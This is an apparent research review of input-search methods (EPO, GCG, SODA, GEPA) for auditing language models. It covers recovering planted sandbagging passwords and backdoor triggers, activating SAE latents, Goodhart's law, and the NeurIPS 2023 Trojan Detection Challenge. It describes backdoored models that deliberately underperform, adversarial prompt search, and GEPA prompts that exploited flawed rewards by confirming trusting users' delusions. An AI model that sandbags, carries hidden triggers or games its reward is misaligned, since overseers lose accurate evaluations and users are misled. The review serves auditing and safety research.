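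Graham and colleagues also drew 50 prefixes from each method's searches and tested them on the password models, putting each prefix before ten science questions. The prefixes lowered accuracy somewhat, but less than the real password did and less consistently. The researchers take this as a sign that EPO and GCG can elicit sandbagging even when they fail to find a longer password.

The comparison doesn't quite support that reading. Its random prefixes show how much harm any extra text does, but they don't usually contain a second question for the model. Showing that a prefix works on ten different questions doesn't help much either, because an instruction to list the alphabet could interfere with all ten for the same reason.

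The paper is inconsistent about where these shortcuts occurred. The main text of the 2026 version discusses them under the bypass models, while the appendix lists them under the temporal task. The examples fit neither, because they involve an original question, an incorrect answer and a password, which together describe the models trained on science questions. In the June 2025 version, the paragraph on shortcuts came at the end of the discussion of all the backdoored models, so it may have ended up under the bypass models during revision. The paper is also inconsistent about password length, since the bypass phrases are 5 to 11 tokens long but the results mention finding single-token passwords.

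These errors prevent readers from calculating how often each type occurred, though they don't make the examples less real. Graham and colleagues report "many instances" but give no count like the one for the stories. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that the temporal or bypass models are prone to question switching.

### Is the logit difference the wrong target?

*Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a search with a badly specified target. The search looked for inputs that made a list of refusal phrases unlikely, and it found some that changed the style of the model's answers, so the model could still refuse in words that weren't on the list.

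In the June 2025 version of their paper, Graham and colleagues similarly suggest that their target, the logit difference, is "too indirect" to lead the search to the trigger. In the auditing model, for example, many things besides an audit log can cause wrong answers, and it takes several suitable tokens to suggest an audit. EPO never produced a prefix that passed for one of the real audit logs.

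To test the idea, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to detect the auditing trigger. They then ran EPO again to maximise a probe's output instead of the logit difference. The new texts came much closer to the trigger. One began "Issue ValueError auditing bootstrap deadlock", which isn't fluent but contains the word "auditing" among terms that might appear in a system log.

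This suggests that EPO could find relevant text and that the logit difference at least partly caused its failure. The probe isn't a solution for a real audit, because training it required examples of the trigger, and an auditor who had those would have little reason to run the search.

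## What happens when the target is an internal activation?

A probe is one way to aim a search at a model's internal activations instead of its output. Graham and colleagues also search for texts that activate SAE latents. The researchers chose "flower" as a password, but what a latent responds to emerged when the SAE was trained. People worked out afterwards what the latent seems to detect, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

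The intended meaning of a latent is therefore a hypothesis. If a search finds a text that activates the latent but doesn't fit the hypothesis, either the text is a shortcut or the hypothesis is wrong. The same trick can also be a shortcut for one target and a correct answer for another. Putting "rash" into the healthcare story was a shortcut, but if a latent detects the token "off", the search should find a text containing "off".

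### How a text can activate a latent

At every token, the SAE computes the activation of latent i as

z_i = φ(w_i · h + b_i)

where h is the list of activations in one layer of the model, w_i is a direction that belongs to the latent and b_i is a constant. The function φ sets low values to zero, so most latents are off at any given token. In the main version of the task, the target is the highest value of z_i anywhere in the text. One token is enough to score well, and the others only have to help it or stay fluent.

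Anything that moves h along w_i raises the activation, including unrelated features whose directions overlap with w_i. Suppose a mention of a celebrity adds 5 to the activation of a "celebrities" latent. Ten unrelated features, each with strength 5 and an overlap of 0.1 with the latent's direction, would also add 10 × 5 × 0.1 = 5. A text could therefore activate the latent without mentioning anyone famous. Cardoso and colleagues expect this kind of interference mainly at low activations, which makes sense because a very high activation would need many small overlaps to add up.

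### The latent results in ContextBench

Graham and colleagues picked their latents by hand from two public collections, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted the latents to vary in density, vocabulary and locality. Density is the share of tokens that activate the latent, vocabulary is the variety of those tokens, and locality is whether the activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a passage. For example, a semicolon detector is local and has a tiny vocabulary, while a latent for German text is global and has a large one. They ranked each property as low, medium or high, and the set covers all 27 combinations. They excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%.

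Activation scales differ between latents, so Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the latent's highest activation among examples from a text corpus. A score of 1 should therefore mean that a text activates the latent as strongly as the best corpus example. The examples come from Neuronpedia, a public website that shows the texts that activate each latent most, along with an automatically generated description. As a baseline, they gave GPT-4o the examples and the description and asked it to write a text that would activate the latent. The EPO variants received neither the examples nor the description.

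The summary scores cover only the 102 Gemma latents and only texts within the fluency limits:

| Source of the text | Mean score | 95% interval | Latents with a text within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 3.02 to 4.70 | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 2.80 to 4.47 | 101 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 2.51 to 3.85 | 101 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 1.54 to 2.82 | 80 |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | 0.50 to 1.49 | 99 |
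| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.36 to 0.53 | 75 |

The intervals for the three EPO variants overlap, but EPO-Inpainting did slightly better than plain EPO when compared latent by latent, winning on 60% of latents and losing on 37%. GPT-4o's texts averaged less than half the activation of the best corpus example, even though the model had corpus examples to imitate.

The scaling is imperfect. If the divisor is the highest corpus activation, no corpus example should score above 1, but one scores 35.38. So the divisor was far too small for at least one latent, which would inflate the EPO scores too. Some scores are also negative, which shouldn't happen after φ, so the researchers may have measured the activations before that step. Counting wins is safer because it doesn't depend on the size of the ratio, and EPO's best text beat the best corpus example on about 95% of latents.

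Graham and colleagues also tried using the average activation over the whole text as the target. This worked less well, though it might seem better suited to latents that respond to long passages. The scores are also hard to interpret. The best EPO texts for different latents scored from about −120 to 651, possibly because some of the divisors were close to zero.

EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting improved most on latents that respond to the widest range of words. If a latent fires only on semicolons, a search can gain little once the text contains one. When a latent responds to many words, a search can combine them in ways that people rarely do.

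One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to "for example", "i.e." and similar phrases. When Thompson and colleagues used EPO to search for texts that activate it strongly, the search produced texts that stacked these phrases, such as "ie for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's texts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than anything the researchers found in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The neuron also responded to the misspelling "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues call the stacked phrases adversarial attacks, but these texts contain what the neuron normally responds to, in an unusual concentration, so they are shortcuts only if the intended trigger includes normal usage.

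### A gamed feature or a wrong label?

Two of the latents in ContextBench show how hard it can be to tell whether a search has gamed a latent or revealed what it detects. The first seems to respond to recent celebrities, judging by its strongest corpus examples. The EPO variants activated it more strongly with text that mentioned famous people from the past. If "recent celebrities" is the right label, the search gamed the latent. But the latent may detect famous people in general, and the strongest corpus examples may happen to be recent.

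A researcher could test this by comparing ordinary, unoptimised sentences about famous people from the past with sentences about obscure people from the same period. If only the sentences about famous people activate the latent, the label was too narrow. If neither group does, something else in the optimised texts is responsible, and the search probably did game the latent. Without that test, I think it would probably be a mistake to assume that the label needs correcting, however plausible that sounds.

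The evidence for a wrong label is stronger for the second latent. GPT-4o's texts, which were based on Neuronpedia's description, activated the latent much less than EPO's did. Texts from the EPO variants showed that it fires mostly on the digit 1. So texts that fit the description don't activate the latent strongly, while some that have nothing to do with it do. If EPO had only gamed the latent, texts that fit the label would still activate it strongly. Recent celebrities do activate the first latent, so its label is at worst incomplete.

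Graham and colleagues accept that a shortcut can be informative. They argue that if a latent responds to wording even though its label names a concept, this is a fact about the latent. They separate informative shortcuts from meaningless ones by reading the texts. This relies heavily on judgement, and any surprising text could pass as a discovery. Their count of shortcuts doesn't help here because it covers only the stories.

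### Feature visualisation in image models

Researchers who study image models ran into this problem years earlier. In feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to activate a chosen neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that this alone produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activates the neuron. They describe the patterns as "kind of cheating", because the patterns activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. The cause isn't fully understood, but it seems to be partly that some layers skip pixels as they scan an image. This leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search follows.

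The usual remedy is a regulariser, an extra term or constraint that favours natural-looking images. Some regularisers penalise fine detail, but this also suppresses real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at each step, so that a pattern has to survive small changes. The strongest use a second model trained on real images and give the most realistic results, but it can be unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the second model.

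The fluency term in EPO is a regulariser of this last kind, and rewriting by GPT-4o or LLaDA is a stronger regulariser of the same kind. A natural phrase in an EPO-Assist text might be there because it activates the latent, or just because GPT-4o supplied it and the search objective didn't favour removing it.

Even a realistic image may show only one of the things that activate a neuron. In one example from Olah and colleagues, the optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then added a term that made several images differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to the fur.

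Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested how far such images can be trusted. They first built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with their ordinary behaviour. One method, in simplified form, replaces a neuron's response with

new(x) = old(x) + max(0, g(x) − m)

where g responds to a pattern the researchers choose and m is at least as high as any value g reaches on natural images. For a natural image the second term is zero, so the network behaves as before. Optimisation pushes g above m, and from then on the chosen pattern dominates the visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to give all 512 units in one layer of an image classifier nearly identical visualisations, without any change in its accuracy.

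This works only if someone tampers with the network, which the researchers think may rarely happen. But the method depends on a gap between the activations reached by optimisation and those reached by natural inputs, and scores of 3 or more in ContextBench suggest a similar gap for many latents.

Geirhos and colleagues then examined Inception-V1, an unmodified image classifier. For output neurons with a known meaning, such as "cat", they compared how the network processed the neuron's visualisation with how it processed photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs from the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different classes. The visualisations scored roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

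So the visualisation and images of real cats activated the "cat" neuron largely by different routes through the network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The result may not carry over fully to text, since a fluent sentence is probably closer to ordinary language than a synthetic image is to a photograph. Researchers could make the same layer-by-layer comparison between EPO's texts and corpus examples.

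### Can small edits move a latent?

A different test starts from ordinary text and changes a single token at a time. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a version of GCG to replace each token in turn or add one at the end, and averaged the results over all positions. After each text they added "The previous sentence is about" and read the SAE's latents at the last token, where the model should be summarising the content. The tests covered Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, with 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination of dataset, model and SAE. One dataset paired harmful requests with harmless ones, and another paired business news with sports news.

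The main results are for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the harmful requests. A single token could switch more than 60% of the selected latents on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. One edit could also nearly double the overlap between the text's active latents and those of an unrelated text.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's own activations to check whether the edits had changed the meaning. Each probe detected one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. After the edits, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. They conclude that the model's representation stayed largely intact while the SAE's description of it changed.

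That conclusion is a bit too strong. If an edit puts "football" into a harmful request, the request may still be harmful, but it would be correct for a sports latent to activate. The probe would miss this change in meaning. Li and colleagues also assume that small edits make small changes in meaning, which fails for a word like "not". They count a latent as active if its activation rises from zero to any positive value, so the results don't show that one token can produce the very high activations that EPO reaches.

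A second test controlled better for meaning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, about 30% of the most active latents changed, but the success rate for switching a selected latent on or off was 0.0% for every model.

The synonyms' failure to switch latents on is uninformative. The researchers targeted the latents with the lowest activation, and the adversarial search couldn't switch those on either, probably because many never fire on anything. The failure to switch latents off is more useful, because the targets were the text's strongest latents and a deliberate search could usually switch such latents off. Strong latents therefore seem fairly stable under ordinary rewording but fragile when someone optimises against them.

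### What a very high activation shows

The best evidence that high activations are meaningful comes from Cardoso and colleagues. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, judged optimised texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). For GCG, texts with higher activations were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. Texts with higher activations than the best corpus example nearly always had a recognisable pattern. Adding a fluency penalty made no clear difference to the ratings.

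Cardoso and colleagues argue that a latent is a more specific target than an output. A search for wrong answers can succeed by confusing the model in many ways, whereas a search on a latent has to move the activations in one particular direction. Their ratings support this, but the raters could see an explanation of each latent and its corpus examples, which makes a pattern easier to spot. The top rating also required a match with those examples. The study therefore shows that high-scoring texts usually agree with what people already believed about a latent, but it is less informative about latents whose labels are wrong.

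Mathematics also limits what a latent's maximum can reveal. Two latents could both reach their highest activation on the same sentence about Cleopatra and their lowest on the same blank line, even though one responds to every famous person and the other only to that sentence. A researcher who saw only these extremes couldn't tell the latents apart. Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without strong assumptions about the function, no method that sees only the extremes can guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than guessing the midpoint, which can be wrong by half the range. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so it is compatible with Cardoso and colleagues' finding that most real latents are better behaved than this worst case.

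In Pythia-12B, activations of the "example" neuron above 5 almost always come from phrases related to examples, but many other kinds of text produce activations up to 5. Someone who read only the highest-scoring texts would give the neuron a label that doesn't fit much of its activation range.

A high activation also doesn't show that the model uses a direction for anything. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers. They had no reason to think these directions meant anything, yet EPO found texts that pushed the model's activations much further along them than random prompts did. When the researchers kept only texts with a cross-entropy below 6, EPO did slightly worse than a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text.

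Anyone can run this model on an optimised text and confirm that the text activates the latent. To learn what the latent normally does, a researcher also needs to see ordinary texts that activate it strongly, moderately and weakly, and to test whether changing the latent changes the output. This test matters for Bloom's proposal to search on the latents behind a bad behaviour, because a latent may merely tend to be active when the behaviour occurs. A search could then drive the latent to a record high while the model continues to behave well.

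## Why does the search reach shortcuts before the intended trigger?

Three causes probably contribute. Many different inputs produce the same output. A multi-token trigger may not raise the target until every token is in place. And a search that changes one token at a time tends to stay close to the first good text it finds. Researchers have measured how much of a model's output a short input can control, but they have mostly inferred the other two causes from failed searches.

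### Many inputs produce the same output

With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, roughly the size of Gemma's, there are about 10^54 possible ten-token prefixes, but a multiple-choice question has only four answers. An enormous number of prefixes must therefore lead to the same answer. This doesn't show that many prefixes lead to a wrong answer, though, because the model might answer correctly whatever the prefix.

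Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested how far a short prompt can push a model. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a token for the model to predict next. They then searched for up to ten tokens to put before the passage that would make the chosen token the top prediction, using GCG for prompts of four tokens or more. The password searches in ContextBench have the same layout, but these models had no planted trigger. The results for one of them, Falcon-7b, were:

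| Token the model should predict | Share reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in the passage | 97.2% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% |
| A token drawn evenly from the most likely to the least likely | 46.4% |

The first row is the least surprising, because the actual next token is often likely anyway. The last row is more striking, because some of the model's lowest-ranked tokens became its top prediction after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. All three figures are lower bounds, since the search can fail even when a working prompt exists.

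A wrong option in a multiple-choice question is probably among the model's 75 most likely tokens, because the format makes all the options plausible. So for most questions, some ten-token prefix would probably make even a clean model answer wrongly. The logit difference is an even easier target, because the wrong answer only has to score higher than one other token.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. If the output is too far from the desired one, no prefix of a given length can correct it. The limit grows in proportion to the number of prefix tokens, so a longer prefix leaves fewer outputs provably out of reach. An auditor who lengthens the prefix to fit a longer password therefore probably makes room for more shortcuts too.

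Longer outputs are harder to force. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token context to make Pythia-70M, a very small model, produce a randomly chosen continuation. A 50% success rate required replacing about 12 tokens to force one output token, 17 for two and 33 for four. Fort's overall estimate is about eight input tokens per output token, so a three-token phrase would need about 25. This added difficulty supports using "I HATE YOU" as a target. The estimate may not hold for the much larger Llama 2, or for a phrase more natural than random tokens.

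Fort also found that directly changing one token's activations, just after the embedding table, could determine about 24 output tokens in Pythia-70M and more than 100 in two larger models. Fort attributes this to the amount of freedom an attacker has. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 16 bits of control, whereas changing the 512 activations of one token in Pythia-70M gives up to 8,192 bits. Restricting a search to real tokens therefore removes most of its freedom, but leaves enough to change a coarse outcome, such as which of two answers scores higher.

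Bits are also a useful way to see how little the outcome reveals about the trigger. Whether "helium" scores higher than "oxygen" is one bit. A three-token password from a vocabulary of 256,000 is about 54 bits:

3 × log₂(256,000) ≈ 54

The desired outcome alone can't single out the password. Any further guidance has to come from how the score changes during the search.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, measured how much information about the output is needed to recover an input. They gave a 33-million-parameter model random inputs of one to three tokens, recorded what it produced, and ran a search for the exact input:

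| What the search was given | Inputs recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| One output token | 0.7% |
| One hundred output tokens | 16.7% |
| The ten highest logits for one output token | 34.7% |
| All 50,257 logits for one output token | 99.9% |

The search algorithm was the same in every row, so the large differences come from the information in the target. A logit difference is near the less informative end of this range because it reduces two logits to one number. Skapars and colleagues also had the recorded output of the true input, whereas an auditor can only guess what the trigger would produce.

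These inputs can be any string of tokens, including nonsense, but ordinary requests give much weaker control over the output. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for text with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and scored the results with a classifier. Given one request and no examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random levels. The researchers didn't optimise their prompts, and hitting an exact level of formality is harder than changing one answer. Still, there may be far fewer natural sentences that produce a given output than token strings that do.

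### A trigger of several tokens may earn no partial credit

Suppose a program draws ten-token prefixes at random from a vocabulary of V = 256,000. A password of k tokens can start at 11 − k positions, so a prefix contains it with a probability of about

(11 − k) / V^k

Suppose also that one random prefix in 10,000 distracts the model enough to produce a wrong answer. That figure is invented, but it allows a comparison:

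| Password length | Chance that a random prefix contains it | Distracting prefixes for each one with the password |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 4 in 100,000 | 2.6 |
| Two tokens | 1.4 in 10^10 | 700,000 |
| Three tokens | 5 in 10^16 | 2 × 10^11 |

The conclusion for longer passwords barely depends on the invented figure. If only one prefix in a billion distracted the model, distracting prefixes would still be about two million times as common as the three-token password.

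A real search can use gradients instead of drawing prefixes at random, which can change these odds greatly. Suppose the logit difference is −3 without the password "lovely blooming flower" and +3 with it. If the first correct word raises it to −2 and the second raises it to 0, the search can find the words one at a time. Testing every token for each of three positions takes 768,000 runs of the model without a gradient, and far fewer with a useful one. Testing every three-token combination would take about 1.7 × 10^16 runs.

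If the score stays at −3 until all three words are present, the search loses this advantage. "Lovely" then does no more for the score than any other useless word, so the search is no more likely to keep it. Even when only "flower" is missing, the gradient can fail to show that adding it would make the score jump. A question about balloons is easier to build up, because the word "balloons" probably favours "helium" by itself and each further word can strengthen the effect.

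Graham and colleagues failed to recover any password longer than one token. They attribute this to a fundamental difficulty with token-by-token search when nothing is rewarded until the whole sequence appears. The explanation is reasonable, but a failed search is only indirect evidence for it. The model could have learned to react to "flower" alone, in which case part of the password would get some reward. A researcher could test this directly with little effort by putting "lovely", "lovely blooming" and the full phrase before the same questions and comparing the logit differences.

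The gradient may not have helped much, even with the one-token password. If EPO tested 256 candidates at each of its 50 steps, as in the original version of the algorithm, it tried 12,800 swaps per run. If it had picked the new tokens at random, they would have included "flower" in about 5% of runs, and EPO's recovery rate was 5.1%. The same estimate for GCG, with 32 candidates a step, is 0.6%, below its reported 2.5%, so the gradient may have helped there. These comparisons are very rough because the samples are small and the number of candidates is an assumption.

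The experiment with linear probes is better evidence that the target matters. With a probe as the target, EPO's texts came closer to the auditing trigger, and Graham and colleagues report that these texts caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. A probe's output can rise a little with each relevant word, so it may reward partial progress towards the trigger, which the logit difference does not. The probe may also have helped by ruling out question switching and similar shortcuts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

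### A search by single swaps stays near its first success

Even if the full password scores much better than any shortcut, the search still needs a path to it. Here is an invented path from the balloon question to the password, changing one word at a time:

| Prefix | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| "What makes party balloons float?" | 2 |
| "What makes lovely balloons float?" | 1 |
| "What makes lovely blooming float?" | −1 |
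| "What makes lovely blooming flower?" | 4 |

The last prefix is the best of the four, but the score has to fall twice to get there. To follow this path, GCG would have to draw "lovely" and find nothing in that batch that scored above 1, then draw "blooming" and find nothing above −1. With dozens or hundreds of candidates in each batch, GCG is much more likely to find a small improvement to the balloon question.

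A local optimum's basin is the set of texts from which a search climbs to that optimum. If shortcuts are common and easy to build up, most starting texts are probably in the basin of a shortcut. A greedy search then tends to improve the first shortcut it meets.

Graham and colleagues report that EPO got stuck in local minima of the loss (local optima of the target) on the backdoored models, and that it often does so even with random restarts of the population. Running longer than 50 steps did not help, which is consistent with a search that is stuck rather than slow, but extra steps would also not help a search with no signal pointing to the password. Every backdoor run also began with the same sentence, which may have led many of them into the same few local minima. Starting some runs with two of the three password words already in place would help separate these explanations. If the search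 then reliably found the third word, the distance between the usual starting sentence and the password would be a large part of the problem.

Skapars and colleagues test the effect of the search method more cleanly by giving every method the same objective. Their algorithm, SODA, represents every position as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts all the positions together, instead of swapping tokens one at a time. It also restarts periodically from new random weights. SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method. So some of the other methods' failures come from how they search.

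SODA, a better search method, recovered 93.8% of three-token inputs on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 14.0% of six-token inputs and no ten-token inputs. When it had only one output token to work from, it nearly always failed, even on very short inputs. If many texts can satisfy the target logit difference, a better search may reach a shortcut sooner.

### Goodhart's law

The gap between a logit difference and a password is an example of a more general problem. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Three of them fit an input search well:

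| Variant | How the measure fails | Does it fit an input search? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure combines the goal with other influences, and selecting for a high score selects for both | Yes: distraction also raises the score |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Yes: optimised text can be unlike anything in the training data |
| Causal | The goal affects the measure, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal | Yes: the trigger causes wrong answers, but a wrong answer doesn't put the trigger in the text |
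| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | Usually not: the search program has no goals and the model's weights are fixed |

The regressional variant can be written in the notation of S and T. As a simplification, suppose the effects on the score add up:

f(x) = b · 1_T(x) + d(x)

Here 1_T(x) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, b is the trigger's effect, and d(x) is the combined effect of everything else. A text without the trigger is a shortcut if d(x) reaches the threshold τ. Increasing b doesn't remove any of these shortcuts, and it helps only if the search gets close enough to the trigger for b to affect the score.

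The extremal variant may explain the prefix about Japanese women, which was unlike the training logs. The causal variant fits question switching better, because the extra question bypasses the password.

The adversarial variant would apply if a developer trained a model to give auditors misleading results, or if a model detected a search and changed its behaviour in response. Ordinary shortcuts can occur without either. Geirhos and colleagues did something similar to the first when they tampered with an image classifier so that its visualisations showed a pattern they chose.

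The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from training rather than input search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against these imitations, and tracked the gold reward as they went. It first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. When they optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold reward followed

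R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised output distribution has moved from the original, as the square root of their KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero when d = 10. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

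Later work suggests that the distribution of errors matters. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that, if very large errors in the reward are common enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming more useful, even when it is penalised for moving away from the original model. They also used a token search to look for extreme errors in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with such errors being rarer than that.

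An input search may not follow the same curve. Gao and his co-authors started with a measure that tracked quality fairly well, so some optimisation helped. A search for a three-token password may never have that useful early phase. Its logit difference can rise throughout the run while trigger recovery stays at zero, and then stopping early wouldn't help. Researchers could check this with planted triggers by plotting trigger recovery against the number of steps.

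A target can also fail to produce the intended behaviour reliably, even before any search. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for text that reproduces the effect of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding the vector for German directly to Gemma 2 2B produced German answers to only 90% of 30 test prompts. The paper concludes that the search can't exceed this rate, which holds if the text it finds works only by reproducing the vector's effect. A text containing an explicit request for German could do better, and would be another example of reaching the result by a different route.

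### When the exploit appears in plain words

Some searches against a flawed measure produce a readable description of the flaw. GEPA improves a system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. One language model performs a task with the current prompt. A second model reads the answers and their rewards, then writes a better prompt. The process repeats, keeping the prompts that earn the most reward.

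Researchers ran GEPA on three tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made exploitable:

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it.
- In conversations about dubious ideas, the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically, but not with sceptical users.
- In a word game, the model had to criticise its own answers. A grader read the criticism, so the model could earn more by insisting that its answers were correct.

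They also trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights instead of the prompt. They checked whether GEPA's final prompt described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. On all three tasks, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, and they did so more consistently than the reasoning of trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates. One prompt for the conversation task told the model to sort users into sceptics and believers, then debunk the ideas of the first group and confirm those of the second.

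The researchers then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions and keep the rest. In general, the flawed reward fell, performance on the intended task improved and exploitation became less common. But in the conversation task, an instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model support users' delusions. On two of the three tasks, none of GEPA's prompts earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did.

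GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them as instructions. GCG picks tokens by their effect on a score, so the strings it finds don't have to describe how they work. GEPA still found the exploits because the reward was flawed, but its readable prompts made them easier to notice and remove.

This approach would be less useful for finding a planted password. A language model can work out from a few rewards that agreeing with trusting users earns a high score, and then write that down. But it can't work out the password "lovely blooming flower" from a list of wrong answers unless something in the answers or scores points to those words. If distracting the target model raises the score first, the search will probably produce a clearly worded instruction to answer a different question.

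## How often does an input that elicits the behaviour contain the intended trigger?

A 2023 contest scored the same strings separately on elicitation and trigger recovery. The winning team's strings made the model produce the planted output almost every time, but they resembled the planted triggers no more closely than random sentences did.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

"Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. The contest was part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its organisers took two sizes of the language model Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each. Every trigger makes the model continue with one of 100 fixed strings, called payloads, so each payload has ten triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is "Investing a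 chunk of my income fully into magic leap." and the payload is a Linux command that tampers with a system file. The three developers of EPO entered as the team Confirm Labs.

Entrants received the model's weights from before and after the triggers were planted, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. According to CodaLab (2023), the site that hosted the leaderboards, entrants submitted 20 strings for each payload, and each had to be 5 to 50 tokens long.

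Both of the contest's scores use BLEU, a measure of how much one text overlaps another. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formulas. For a submitted string x and a planted trigger y,

BLEU(x, y) = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in x that also occur in y, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences in x that also occur in y, and so on up to four words. B is 1 unless x is shorter than y, in which case it is a penalty, e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of y and x.

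Suppose an entrant guessed "Putting a chunk of my income into stocks" for the trigger above. Six of its eight words match, as do four of seven two-word sequences, three of six three-word sequences and two of five four-word sequences. The overlap comes to 0.54, and the length penalty lowers it to 0.42, which is still a fairly high score for a guess that gets the trigger's topic wrong.

Recall measures trigger recovery. For each planted trigger, it takes the best match among the 20 submitted strings, and then it averages over the payload's ten triggers:

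recall = (1/10) · Σ max BLEU(x, y), with the sum over the triggers y and the maximum over the submitted strings x

REASR, short for reverse-engineered attack success rate, measures elicitation and ignores the triggers. It compares the payload with the text that the model generates after each of the N submitted strings:

REASR = (1/N) · Σ BLEU(generated text, payload)

Maloyan and colleagues report these results:

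| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Three older search methods | 0.105 to 0.131 | 0.030 to 0.056 |
| GCG, using its published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| The winning team, using an improved GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not reported |

Improving GCG raised REASR from 0.068 to 0.987, but recall rose only to 0.167, which is within the range for random sentences. Random sentences score above zero because they share some words with the triggers by accident, and each trigger has 20 chances of a match. A recall of 0.167 therefore doesn't mean the team found one trigger in six. Straznickas and colleagues say no entrant correctly identified the intended triggers.

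The contest ranked entries by the average of the two scores, and the winner averaged 0.577. An entrant could have won without recovering any of the triggers, because an entry that produced every payload perfectly, but matched the triggers only as well as random sentences do, would have scored between 0.57 and 0.585.

In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Anshuman Suri describes the same pattern in a lower-ranked entry. Suri's strings produced the payloads nearly every time, but recall was about 13%. After Suri collected more successful strings for each payload and kept the 20 that made that payload most likely, recall rose to about 16% and the success rate fell slightly.

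### Starting the search at the trigger

Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers themselves, so the search could not miss a trigger by never getting close to it. In the final version of the smaller model, GCG found no better string for about 33% of the triggers and stayed at the trigger. For the rest, it moved to a different string that made the payload more likely. In an earlier version, which the organisers had released for practice, it stayed at the trigger in only 5.5% of cases.

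Fifty steps of GCG cut the loss (minus the log-probability of the payload) by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model. If a trigger originally gave its payload a probability of 50%, a 30% cut would raise that to about 62%, and a 70% cut to about 81%.

Most of the contest's triggers scored worse than some nearby string, so a more powerful search would be more likely to move away from them. This is a harder problem than the one in the invented path from balloons to "lovely blooming flower", where the password scored best but the search couldn't reach it. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives meant to favour the intended triggers, but none did.

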